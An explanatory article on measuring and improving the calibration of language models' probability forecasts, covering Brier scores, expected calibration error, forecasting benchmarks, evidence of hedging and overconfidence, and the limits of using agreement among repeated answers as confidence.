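# Calibrating a Language Model's Forecasts from Outcomes Instead of Its Own Confidence

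## What is calibration, and where does a model's probability come from?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to an event whose outcome nobody yet knows. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce such numbers on request. If a user asks in January whether a central bank will cut its main interest rate by June, a model may write "70%". To find out how often events given a particular probability happen, researchers compare many forecasts with the outcomes of resolved questions, which are questions whose answers are now known. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses.

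A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If the bank cuts its rate in June, that outcome is consistent with a forecast of 70%, but also with 40% or 95%. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast still isn't refuted, because it allowed a 30% chance of no cut.

Checking a forecast against the event's true probability is hard, as the statistician Philip Dawid explains in *On Individual Risk* (2014). We usually find a probability for one case from the frequency among similar cases, but that frequency depends on which features count as similar. It will be different for central banks in general, central banks facing falling inflation, and this bank under this governor. With enough detail, the only case left is the one being forecast. Dawid proposes judging forecasts against outcomes, which doesn't require believing that true probabilities exist.

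If a model gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred independent events, and that probability is right, about 70 of them will happen, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6. The count should fall between 61 and 79 roughly 95% of the time. If only 50 of the events happen, the count is more than four standard deviations too low, and the model's 70% forecasts are clearly too high. A hundred forecasts that all depend on one election provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. A count of 70 also doesn't show that each forecast was right, because fifty events with a 90% chance and fifty with a 50% chance would have the same expected total.

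### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual way to show calibration is a reliability diagram. To draw one, an analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration. If the points for high forecasts lie below the diagonal and those for low forecasts lie above it, the forecaster is overconfident.

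The choice of bins can change a reliability diagram substantially. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal bins and got three drastically different diagrams. They propose choosing the bins automatically with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function to the outcomes.

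Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between forecast and frequency, with each bin weighted by the number of forecasts in it:

ECE = Σ (Nₖ/N) × |average forecast in bin k − share of events in bin k that happened|

An ECE of 0.10 means the forecasts are off by ten percentage points on average. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers "estimated" to "expected" calibration error, because analysts always compute it from a finite sample. Like the diagram, ECE depends on the choice of bins.

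Users of forecasts also want higher probabilities on events that happen than on events that do not. Calibration does not measure this ability, which is called discrimination. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a calibrated forecaster could halve every probability and keep the same AUROC, though its forecasts would no longer be calibrated.

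### The Brier score and its parts

The standard overall score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who always states 50% scores 0.25. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated test of forecasting models, gives this as the score for an uninformed forecast.

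The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. Take a forecaster who believes p and states q. By its own lights, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the only part it can influence, (q − p)², is smallest when q = p. Plain absolute error lacks this property. Someone who believes 70% can expect an absolute error of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Prizes can spoil a proper rule too. Niall MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, notes that when only the winner of a tournament gets anything, players in second and third place do better to abandon their real beliefs near the end and gamble on extreme forecasts.

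Because one number mixes several qualities, analysts split it. The split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 reads

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

The calibration error, which Murphy called reliability, is the average squared gap between each bin's forecast and the frequency of events in that bin. The discrimination term, or resolution, is the average squared gap between each bin's frequency and the base rate f, the share of all forecast events that happened. Base-rate uncertainty is f(1 − f), which depends on the questions, so no forecaster can change it. The decomposition is exact when all forecasts in a bin are equal and approximate otherwise.

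In a small example, a model forecasts 100 events. It gives 50 of them a 90% probability, and 35 of those happen. It gives the other 50 a 20% probability, and 5 of those happen. The base rate is 40%, so the uncertainty term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The bins have frequencies of 70% and 10%, each 30 points from the base rate, so the discrimination term is 0.3² = 0.09. The stated probabilities are 20 and 10 points too high, so the calibration term is half of 0.2² plus half of 0.1², or 0.025. The Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.175. The table compares this model with a copy whose stated probabilities match the frequencies, and with a forecaster who always states the base rate.

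| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 90% or 20% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Same bins, states 70% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.150 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Always states 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.50 |

Relabelling the bins removes the calibration error but does not improve discrimination, and in real data the calibration error is often the smaller of the two. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search. On events after the training cutoff, Claude Opus had a calibration error of 0.012, a discrimination term of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect relabelling would have lowered the score only to 0.181.

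The same model had a worse Brier score, 0.207, on older events that it could have seen in training, even though it was better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't (a resolution of 0.048). Its score was worse because the older questions had a base rate closer to 50%, which raised the uncertainty term, and because the model was less well calibrated on them. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore a poor guide to who forecasts better. For example, a forecaster who always gives the base rate as the chance of rain scores 0.25 where it rains on half of all days and 0.09 where it rains on one day in ten, with no difference in skill.

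Luck also affects comparisons between forecasters who answer the same questions. MacKay imagines events with a true probability of 50% and a forecaster who is always ten points off. This forecaster still has about a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400.

### Three sources of a probability

None of these measures depends on how the number came about. With a language model, researchers can get one in several ways.

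The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one and read what the model writes. This stated probability is available from any model, including those that users can reach only through a company's interface. The format varies. For example, *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) had models rate likelihood from 1 to 10 and rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1.

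Another source is the probabilities a model computes as it writes. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt asks for "Yes" or "No", an analyst can read off both probabilities and compute P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). Not every company gives the access this requires. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), in late 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek exposed the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

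Token probabilities also depend heavily on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept five open models' answers to ordinary factual questions the same and changed only the text before each answer. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, and neither figure is a better measure of the model's actual confidence than the other.

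The third source is repetition. An analyst asks the model the same question 50 times, with the usual randomness in its output switched on, and counts the answers. If 35 runs end in "Yes", the frequency is 70%. For one-token answers, this frequency is close to the token probability, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) points out, because the token probabilities determine how often each answer appears. The two can differ more when the model writes out its reasoning first, because the token probability then depends on one particular line of reasoning, while the frequency covers many. Researchers can also average the stated probabilities from repeated runs instead of counting answers.

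*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 1,614 questions from Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. For the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the stated probability had an ECE of 0.119 and an AUROC of 0.655. The yes-token probability ordered the events about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.656, but its ECE was 0.265. The paper attributes this higher error to the rationale the model wrote before answering, which it says pushed the token probabilities towards 0 or 1. Averaging ten stated probabilities slightly improved both measures, to an ECE of 0.099 and an AUROC of 0.669.

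The sources are not interchangeable, and on factual questions they are only weakly correlated. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), an answer's token probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variance in the model's stated confidence in it.

Dai and colleagues stress that confidence in an answer differs from the probability of an event. A perfect system would give its answer to an arithmetic problem 100%, because the problem has no randomness in it, but a perfect forecaster might still have to state 55% for a close football match. Some studies average the probabilities of all the tokens in a generated answer, which measures certainty about the wording. If a token probability of 0.9 for the answer "No" suggested anything about the forecast, it would be a 10% chance that the event happens.

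*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked models for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, and for a separate rating of their overall confidence in the same matches. The probabilities roughly matched how often those results occurred. The confidence ratings were informative, but they did not work as probabilities of being right. The result a model rated most likely came true in 49.8% of the lowest-confidence forecasts and 73.1% of the highest-confidence ones. Dai and colleagues found such ratings less useful on their own questions, where lower confidence did not generally go with larger errors. This difference between the two settings could only be found by comparing the ratings with outcomes.

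### What it means to do without self-declared confidence

Self-declared confidence is anything a model writes about how sure it is, taken at face value. A forecasting method can avoid relying on it in three distinct senses.

In the strictest sense, the method ignores the probability the model states. It might instead count how often the model answers "Yes" over repeated runs, or take a probability from past frequencies or other forecasters.

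A looser sense keeps the number but treats it as a raw score. If a model's forecasts of 90% have come true 70% of the time, a user reads its next "90%" as 70%. The stated number only sorts events into groups, so any label would work if the model used it consistently, and outcomes determine the probability for each group. In practice, a recalibration map, a function fitted on resolved questions, converts the stated probabilities into corrected ones. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes the simplest version, which replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number.

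The remaining option is to change the model. Developers can train it on resolved questions, with a proper scoring rule as the reward, until users can take its probabilities without adjusting them. The model still states its own probability, but the reason to believe it is the model's record on questions outside the training set.

If the model gives likely and unlikely events the same number, treating that number as a raw score fails, no matter how many outcomes are available. Ignoring the number avoids this problem, but something else must then distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

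### The base-rate forecaster

A forecaster can ignore the model entirely and still be calibrated by stating the base rate for every question. If 40% of similar events happened in the past and that rate holds, its forecasts of 40% will come true 40% of the time. It needs no knowledge of its own certainty or of the details of any question.

Foster and Hart illustrate the weakness of calibration with weather that alternates strictly between rain and sun. One forecaster says 100% on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second 0.25. Dawid uses a similar pair and separates them with a stricter check, which tests calibration on every second day alone. If those are the wet days, the constant forecaster fails because it rains on all of them and the forecast is always 50%.

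A forecaster can guarantee calibration without knowing anything about the weather, as Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998. But the resulting forecasts may not be useful. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) ran a procedure of this kind on hourly rain data from Pittsburgh. After about 2,000 forecasts, the procedure settled on a 35% chance of rain every time, close to the actual rate of about 37% of hours.

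The base-rate forecaster is still hard to beat. Its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, so a model scores better only if its discrimination term is larger than its calibration error. On the Polymarket questions that resolved after the cutoff, Li and colleagues found that the four Claude models beat a constant forecast by only 0.024 to 0.033. The constant forecast had an advantage because it used the exact base rate of the test questions, which nobody would know beforehand. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did worse than the constant.

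## Are the probabilities that models state calibrated as they stand?

The probabilities that language models state are not reliably calibrated. On some sets of questions, a good model's forecasts are within a few percentage points of the observed frequencies, but on others they are off by more than ten points. Some forecasts are too close to 50% and others are too extreme, and both errors occur in systems with high average accuracy.

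### AI forecasters in late 2026

By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as skilled humans. The usual human benchmark is the superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. If the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

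The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has since relied on a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. A separate problem is that forecasters receive the current market price on the benchmark's prediction-market questions, so a system can do well on these by staying close to that price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, reports that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the price by 11 August 2026.

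Tournaments on Metaculus provide similar evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters still clearly beat the site's bots in the second quarter of 2025. By August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with a company that enters such bots, calls these exhibition results rather than stringent head-to-head contests. Most of the leading bots are specialised systems built around language models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

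### Why good accuracy does not settle calibration

A forecaster that separates likely from unlikely events can have a good Brier score even if its probabilities are too extreme. The forecasting company FutureSearch publishes scores showing that this ability and good calibration don't always go together. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's test BTF-2, which has 1,417 questions about events that have already happened. Agents research the questions in a frozen collection of 15 million documents.

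| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch (several agents combined) | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

The square root of the calibration error gives the typical gap between a model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, about 11 percentage points for Gemini and about 5 for Grok. Grok still had the worst Brier score of the five because its forecasts were poor at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't.

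The same holds for models from the second half of 2026. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) had eight models forecast 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, with search limited to material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.173 and 0.181, but their ECEs were 0.058 and 0.110.

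With only 287 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance if its forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, while Claude Opus 5.5's is well above what chance explains. ECE averages absolute gaps, so it doesn't measure whether the forecasts were too extreme or too cautious.

### Evidence of too much caution

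The best-known report of hedging comes from the AIA Forecaster, which a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater built mainly on OpenAI's o3 model. Several copies of the model search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements among them, runs further searches and produces a single forecast. A fixed formula moves this forecast away from 50%.

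Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, added the last step because they found that language models hedge towards 50%. They write that models often forecast around 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. They give two examples of o3's reasoning. In one, o3 had to forecast whether the Brazilian swimmer César Cielo would still hold a world record a month later. It estimated a weekly chance of about 0.13% that someone would break the record, which implies a chance above 99% that the record would last the month. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". In the other, o3 gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise, after finding that it had risen in about 61% of past months. This second example is weak evidence of hedging, because the forecast is almost exactly the base rate.

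The AIA Forecaster's probabilities were too cautious on 498 ForecastBench questions. Its Brier score improved when the team multiplied each forecast's log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by √3, or about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67% and 85% into 95%. The best multiplier was 2.27 (a multiplier of 1 would leave forecasts unchanged). The superforecasters' median forecasts also improved when adjusted this way, with a best multiplier of 1.72, so language models are not alone in being too cautious.

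Part of this excess caution probably comes from combining forecasts. Suppose five runs find a decisive news article and forecast 95%, while five others miss it and forecast 55%. The average is 75%, although anyone who had read everything the ten runs found would forecast about 95%. The AIA team's result is about combined forecasts, so it does not show that each run was too cautious by the same amount.

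FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a different kind of caution. In a test set in October 2025, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was asked whether New York's mayoral election would draw more than 1.3 million ballots. The agent noted that the primary had drawn 1.1 million and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million. But it called this ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast a 25% chance. More than two million people voted. On another question, the agent correctly described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto and cited a precedent, but gave the event an 8% chance. The Council adopted such a resolution on 17 November.

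Both forecasts fit a lean towards "no" rather than a hedge towards 50%. FutureSearch compares this lean to the forecasting adage that things don't happen. An 8% forecast is already far from 50%, and the AIA team's formula would have lowered it to about 1%. But both examples come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, and such an audit would find some 8% forecasts that came true even if the agent were perfectly calibrated. The election case is stronger evidence because the agent's own arithmetic pointed to "yes". However, the audit also found an error in the other direction, an 85% forecast that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% by the end of the year, when it lost about 5%. The audit shows that the agent's conclusions sometimes depart from the analysis before them, but not how often.

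Reluctance to state near-certainty need not hurt accuracy. On FutureSearch's newer test, BTF-3, Claude Opus 5 had the best score of any single model, and it made fewer forecasts with at least 98% certainty than most of the others.

### Evidence of overconfidence

Other tests have found the opposite error. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models without search 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All the questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer is "yes".

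Nel's headline result is an ECE of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but the GPT-5.2 figure is unreliable. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It apparently reported confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so a confident "no" was counted as a high probability of "yes". It is safer to compare each model's average confidence in the side its number favoured with its share of correct answers.

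| Model | Average confidence | Correct answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

All five models were overconfident by this measure. With 300 questions, though, the share of correct answers has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so Claude's gap alone could be due to chance. Claude's most extreme forecasts are clearer evidence of overconfidence. It gave 20 events a probability of at least 90%, averaging 95%, and 14 of them happened. It gave 36 events less than 10%, averaging 5%, and seven of those happened.

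The error is more lopsided in EF-8B, a small model built for forecasting. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) plots the model's stated probabilities against the results of 3,020 forecasts and finds them nearly calibrated below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts of 93% were correct 70% of the time, and forecasts of 75% only 44% of the time.

The largest gaps appear when models predict their own success. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average stated chance on the 87 valid problems was 61.7%, and it resolved nine of them, or 10.3%. Selecting problems this way makes the gap larger than it would be on a random list, because a model that picks problems it expects to solve will pick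 many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The stated chances were still useful for ranking the problems, since the model resolved four of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) avoided this selection by using a fixed set of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model tested overestimated its success rate. Stronger Claude models overestimated theirs by less, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

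### How both findings can hold

The difficulty of the questions explains part of the disagreement. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, most released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and, with one exception, underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

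To vary difficulty without changing the task, the team asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age. The models then stated the chance that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The team took the true probability for each guess from American life tables. On average, the models stated 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the twenty-year range, where it was 92.0%. Stated confidence rose as the task became easier, but by less than it should have. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect and have long observed it in people.

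The effect could explain why the AIA Forecaster hedged while models were overconfident on Kalshi questions. Alur and colleagues call ForecastBench relatively easy, and their agents could search for news. Nel's models had no search and got about a third of their questions wrong. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models and the questions also differed.

Wang and colleagues ran the same models on the same questions with and without search. Search lowered ECE for seven of the eight models. For the eighth, Qwen3.6-35B, ECE rose from 0.125 to 0.139 even though accuracy improved. More information usually brings stated probabilities closer to observed frequencies, but it can also make a model more confident than the new evidence justifies.

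Measured calibration also depends on whether researchers score single runs or averages. A single run contains random variation, so most other runs would have given lower probabilities for some of its 95% forecasts. This makes single extreme forecasts look overconfident. Averaging removes much of the variation but can make the forecasts underconfident, as in the example of the ten runs. The well-calibrated match forecasts in *LLM-SoccerArena* were averages over seven model versions, so individual versions could still have erred in opposite directions.

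The studies also measure different quantities. The probability of an event can be below 50%, but confidence in a chosen answer to a yes-or-no question should not be, since the model could choose the other answer. A model that leans towards "no" can give too low a probability to rare events that happen and still report high confidence in its answers. GPT-5.2's numbers on the Kalshi questions show how easily a prompt can confuse the two quantities. A model's predictions of its own success are a third quantity, because they depend on the model's abilities as well as on outside events.

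Calibration on question answering is weak evidence of calibration on forecasts. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models four-option questions and had them state the probability that each answer was correct. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in FutureSearch's examples of excessive caution, stated probabilities close to its actual accuracy, with a smoothed calibration error of 0.059. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an error of 0.115, and the accuracy of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite barely changed with its stated confidence.

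Good calibration over a whole set of questions can also hide errors on one topic. Alexander reports that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Repeated errors in the same direction can show miscalibration, which a single forecast like this cannot.

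### Proposed causes

Researchers most often blame miscalibration on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people prefer, but they disagree about its effect. Alur and colleagues think RLHF probably makes models hedge, and FutureSearch suggests that pressure against overconfidence may leave models unwilling to state justified conclusions. Nel proposes that people rate uncertain answers as less helpful, which would push models towards overconfidence, and Michael and colleagues raise the same possibility. None of the four tested their explanation. A test would compare one model before and after RLHF on the same resolved questions. Until someone reports such a comparison for forecasts, these explanations remain guesses.

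*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) proposes another explanation, that models imitate how people express confidence without having learned how often people are right when they do. This would fit several of the errors above, but the paper presents it as an argument, not an experimental result.

Models, like people, tend to give round numbers. In the life-expectancy task, 91.4% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Token probabilities almost never showed this pattern. But rounding cannot explain the large errors, because moving a probability to the nearest multiple of five changes it by at most 2.5 points and adds only about 0.0002 to the average Brier score of an otherwise calibrated forecaster. Rounding matters more for rare events,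 where the difference between 1% and 5% may decide whether a precaution is worth taking.

The effect of difficulty has better support, because Michael and colleagues varied difficulty directly. They attribute the effect to noise. If confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy, it will change too little when accuracy changes. The experiment established the effect, but not that noise causes it.

Studies conflict on whether longer reasoning improves calibration. Nel suggests that a long chain of reasoning may reinforce a model's first guess, but the main evidence for this is GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE), which is faulty. In the life-expectancy task, reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Barkan and colleagues found no such advantage when models predicted their success at multi-step programming tasks.

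Asking models to be calibrated is not enough. Nel told the models in the prompt that their 70% forecasts should be right about 70% of the time, and they were still overconfident. Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging.

EF-8B's miscalibration, at least, seems to come from the scale of its stated probabilities rather than the information behind them. Researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model that takes the network's internal activity as input, to predict whether each answer was correct. The probe separated right from wrong answers no better than the stated probabilities did (AUROC 0.756 against 0.758), but it was better calibrated (ECE 0.044 against 0.093).

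## Can agreement among repeated answers replace stated confidence?

An analyst can ask a model the same question repeatedly, often 8 to 64 times, and take the most common answer. The analyst then uses the share of runs that gave this answer, called the sample agreement, as the confidence instead of the number the model states. If 40 of 50 runs end in "C", the answer is C and the agreement is 80%.

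Researchers call the use of agreement among repeated answers self-consistency. It began as a way to get more accurate answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) describes its later use as a confidence score, for example to decide when a cheap model should pass a question to an expensive one.

As Althoubi (2026) explains in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, using agreement in place of stated confidence assumes that an unsure model gives different answers on different runs, so agreement is evidence of correctness. Suppose a maths problem has a whole-number answer from 0 to 999, and a model finds the right number in 20 of 50 runs. If the other 30 runs each give a different wrong number, the right number wins easily. If all 30 give the same wrong number, that number wins with 60% agreement.

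Even when wrong answers scatter, the level of agreement is not the probability of being right. If 20 of 50 runs give the same answer and the other 30 give unrelated ones, agreement is only 40%, but the repeated answer is almost certainly correct. On yes-or-no questions, wrong answers can't scatter because there is only one wrong answer, so agreement can never fall below 50%.

### Why agreement is not the probability of an event

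Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and the prompt allows only "yes" or "no". If the model always picks the likelier answer, 50 runs will all produce "yes" and agreement will be 100%. Agreement here measures how predictable the model's answer is, not how likely the event is. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 100% has an expected Brier score of 0.30, which is worse than 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

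The share of "yes" answers equals the model's probability only if the model randomises in proportion to its belief. For example, a model that thinks an event is 70% likely would have to answer "yes" in 70% of runs. Training that rewards correct answers favours answering "yes" every time instead, because if the 70% is accurate, that is right 70% of the time, while randomising is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

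In practice a model's probability estimate also varies from run to run. If the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean p and standard deviation s, and the model answers "yes" whenever its estimate is above 0.5, the share of "yes" answers is Φ((p − 0.5)/s), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

| Average estimate | Share of "yes" if s is 2 points | Share of "yes" if s is 10 points | Share of "yes" if the model randomises in proportion |
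|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 99% | 69% | 55% |
| 70% | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Events with a 70% chance and events with a 90% chance get almost the same score, and no recalibration map can separate events with equal scores. The share of answers that agree also depends on s, so if a model becomes more stable, its answers will agree more often on the same 55% event even if it has learned nothing about that event.

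### Whether models randomise in proportion to a belief

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models can randomise when told exactly which probabilities to use. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. Swapping the probabilities switched its constant answer from A to B, so the instruction did affect its choice.

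Raising the temperature, the usual way to make output more random, would not have solved the problem. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities of the next token, but on some of the team's targets the gap between the two leading options was so large that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature near 17, and the interface allowed at most 2. Eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time also failed, including step-by-step instructions for drawing at random.

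Training models to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between the requested and the produced distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, for three open models before and after training. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. However, on the 70/30 choice alone, the trained Llama model was only about two points off.

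A model can even favour the less likely outcome. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small Qwen model that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave the answer "heads" a probability of 67.8%. That probability fell to 4.1% after they trained the model with a reward for outcomes that were too rare among its samples. The best method without training removed only 19% of the average error.

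The evidence from these experiments is indirect because the researchers supplied the probabilities, whereas a forecaster has to form its own. Still, a model that cannot answer in a 70/30 ratio when told to is unlikely to do so when it has to work out the ratio itself. Dai and colleagues also found that yes-token probabilities were poorly calibrated on real forecasting questions. Those probabilities determine how often the model would answer "yes" once it has reasoned, which suggests that the frequency of its answers would be poorly calibrated too.

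Even if a model gave each answer in exact proportion to the probability it assigned that answer, counting its answers would not help much. The count would estimate a probability the model could have stated directly, and would add noise. At a probability of 70%, for example, the estimate from 50 runs has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. If the model's probability were miscalibrated, the estimate would be too.

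### How well agreement tracks correct answers

The case for using agreement is stronger on questions that already have a correct answer, because the analyst only wants to know whether the model is right. Ding's audit is the largest test of agreement on such questions. In a graduate computer science course, 53 participants (the "runners") questioned three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, repeating each question 50 times, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers.

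Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct. A rank correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means an identical order. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement was always informative, but usually only weakly.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers, but this consistency did not make it more accurate. On GPQA, its average agreement was 89% and its majority answer was right 48% of the time, while GPT-4.1 mini had 82% agreement and 52% accuracy on the same questions. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning first, 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong.

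These models are old, and GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, does not reason at length before it answers and is far behind the best models of late 2026. The participants also wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding later repeated the main comparison on 48 questions, this time recording the model version, and again found that GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed more, although its accuracy was equal.

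A small check on newer models gave mixed results. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong, and the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.74. These figures are rough because the check used ten samples per question and did not control temperature. Some of the errors may also be due to the questions or answer key, since a minority of GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabelled.

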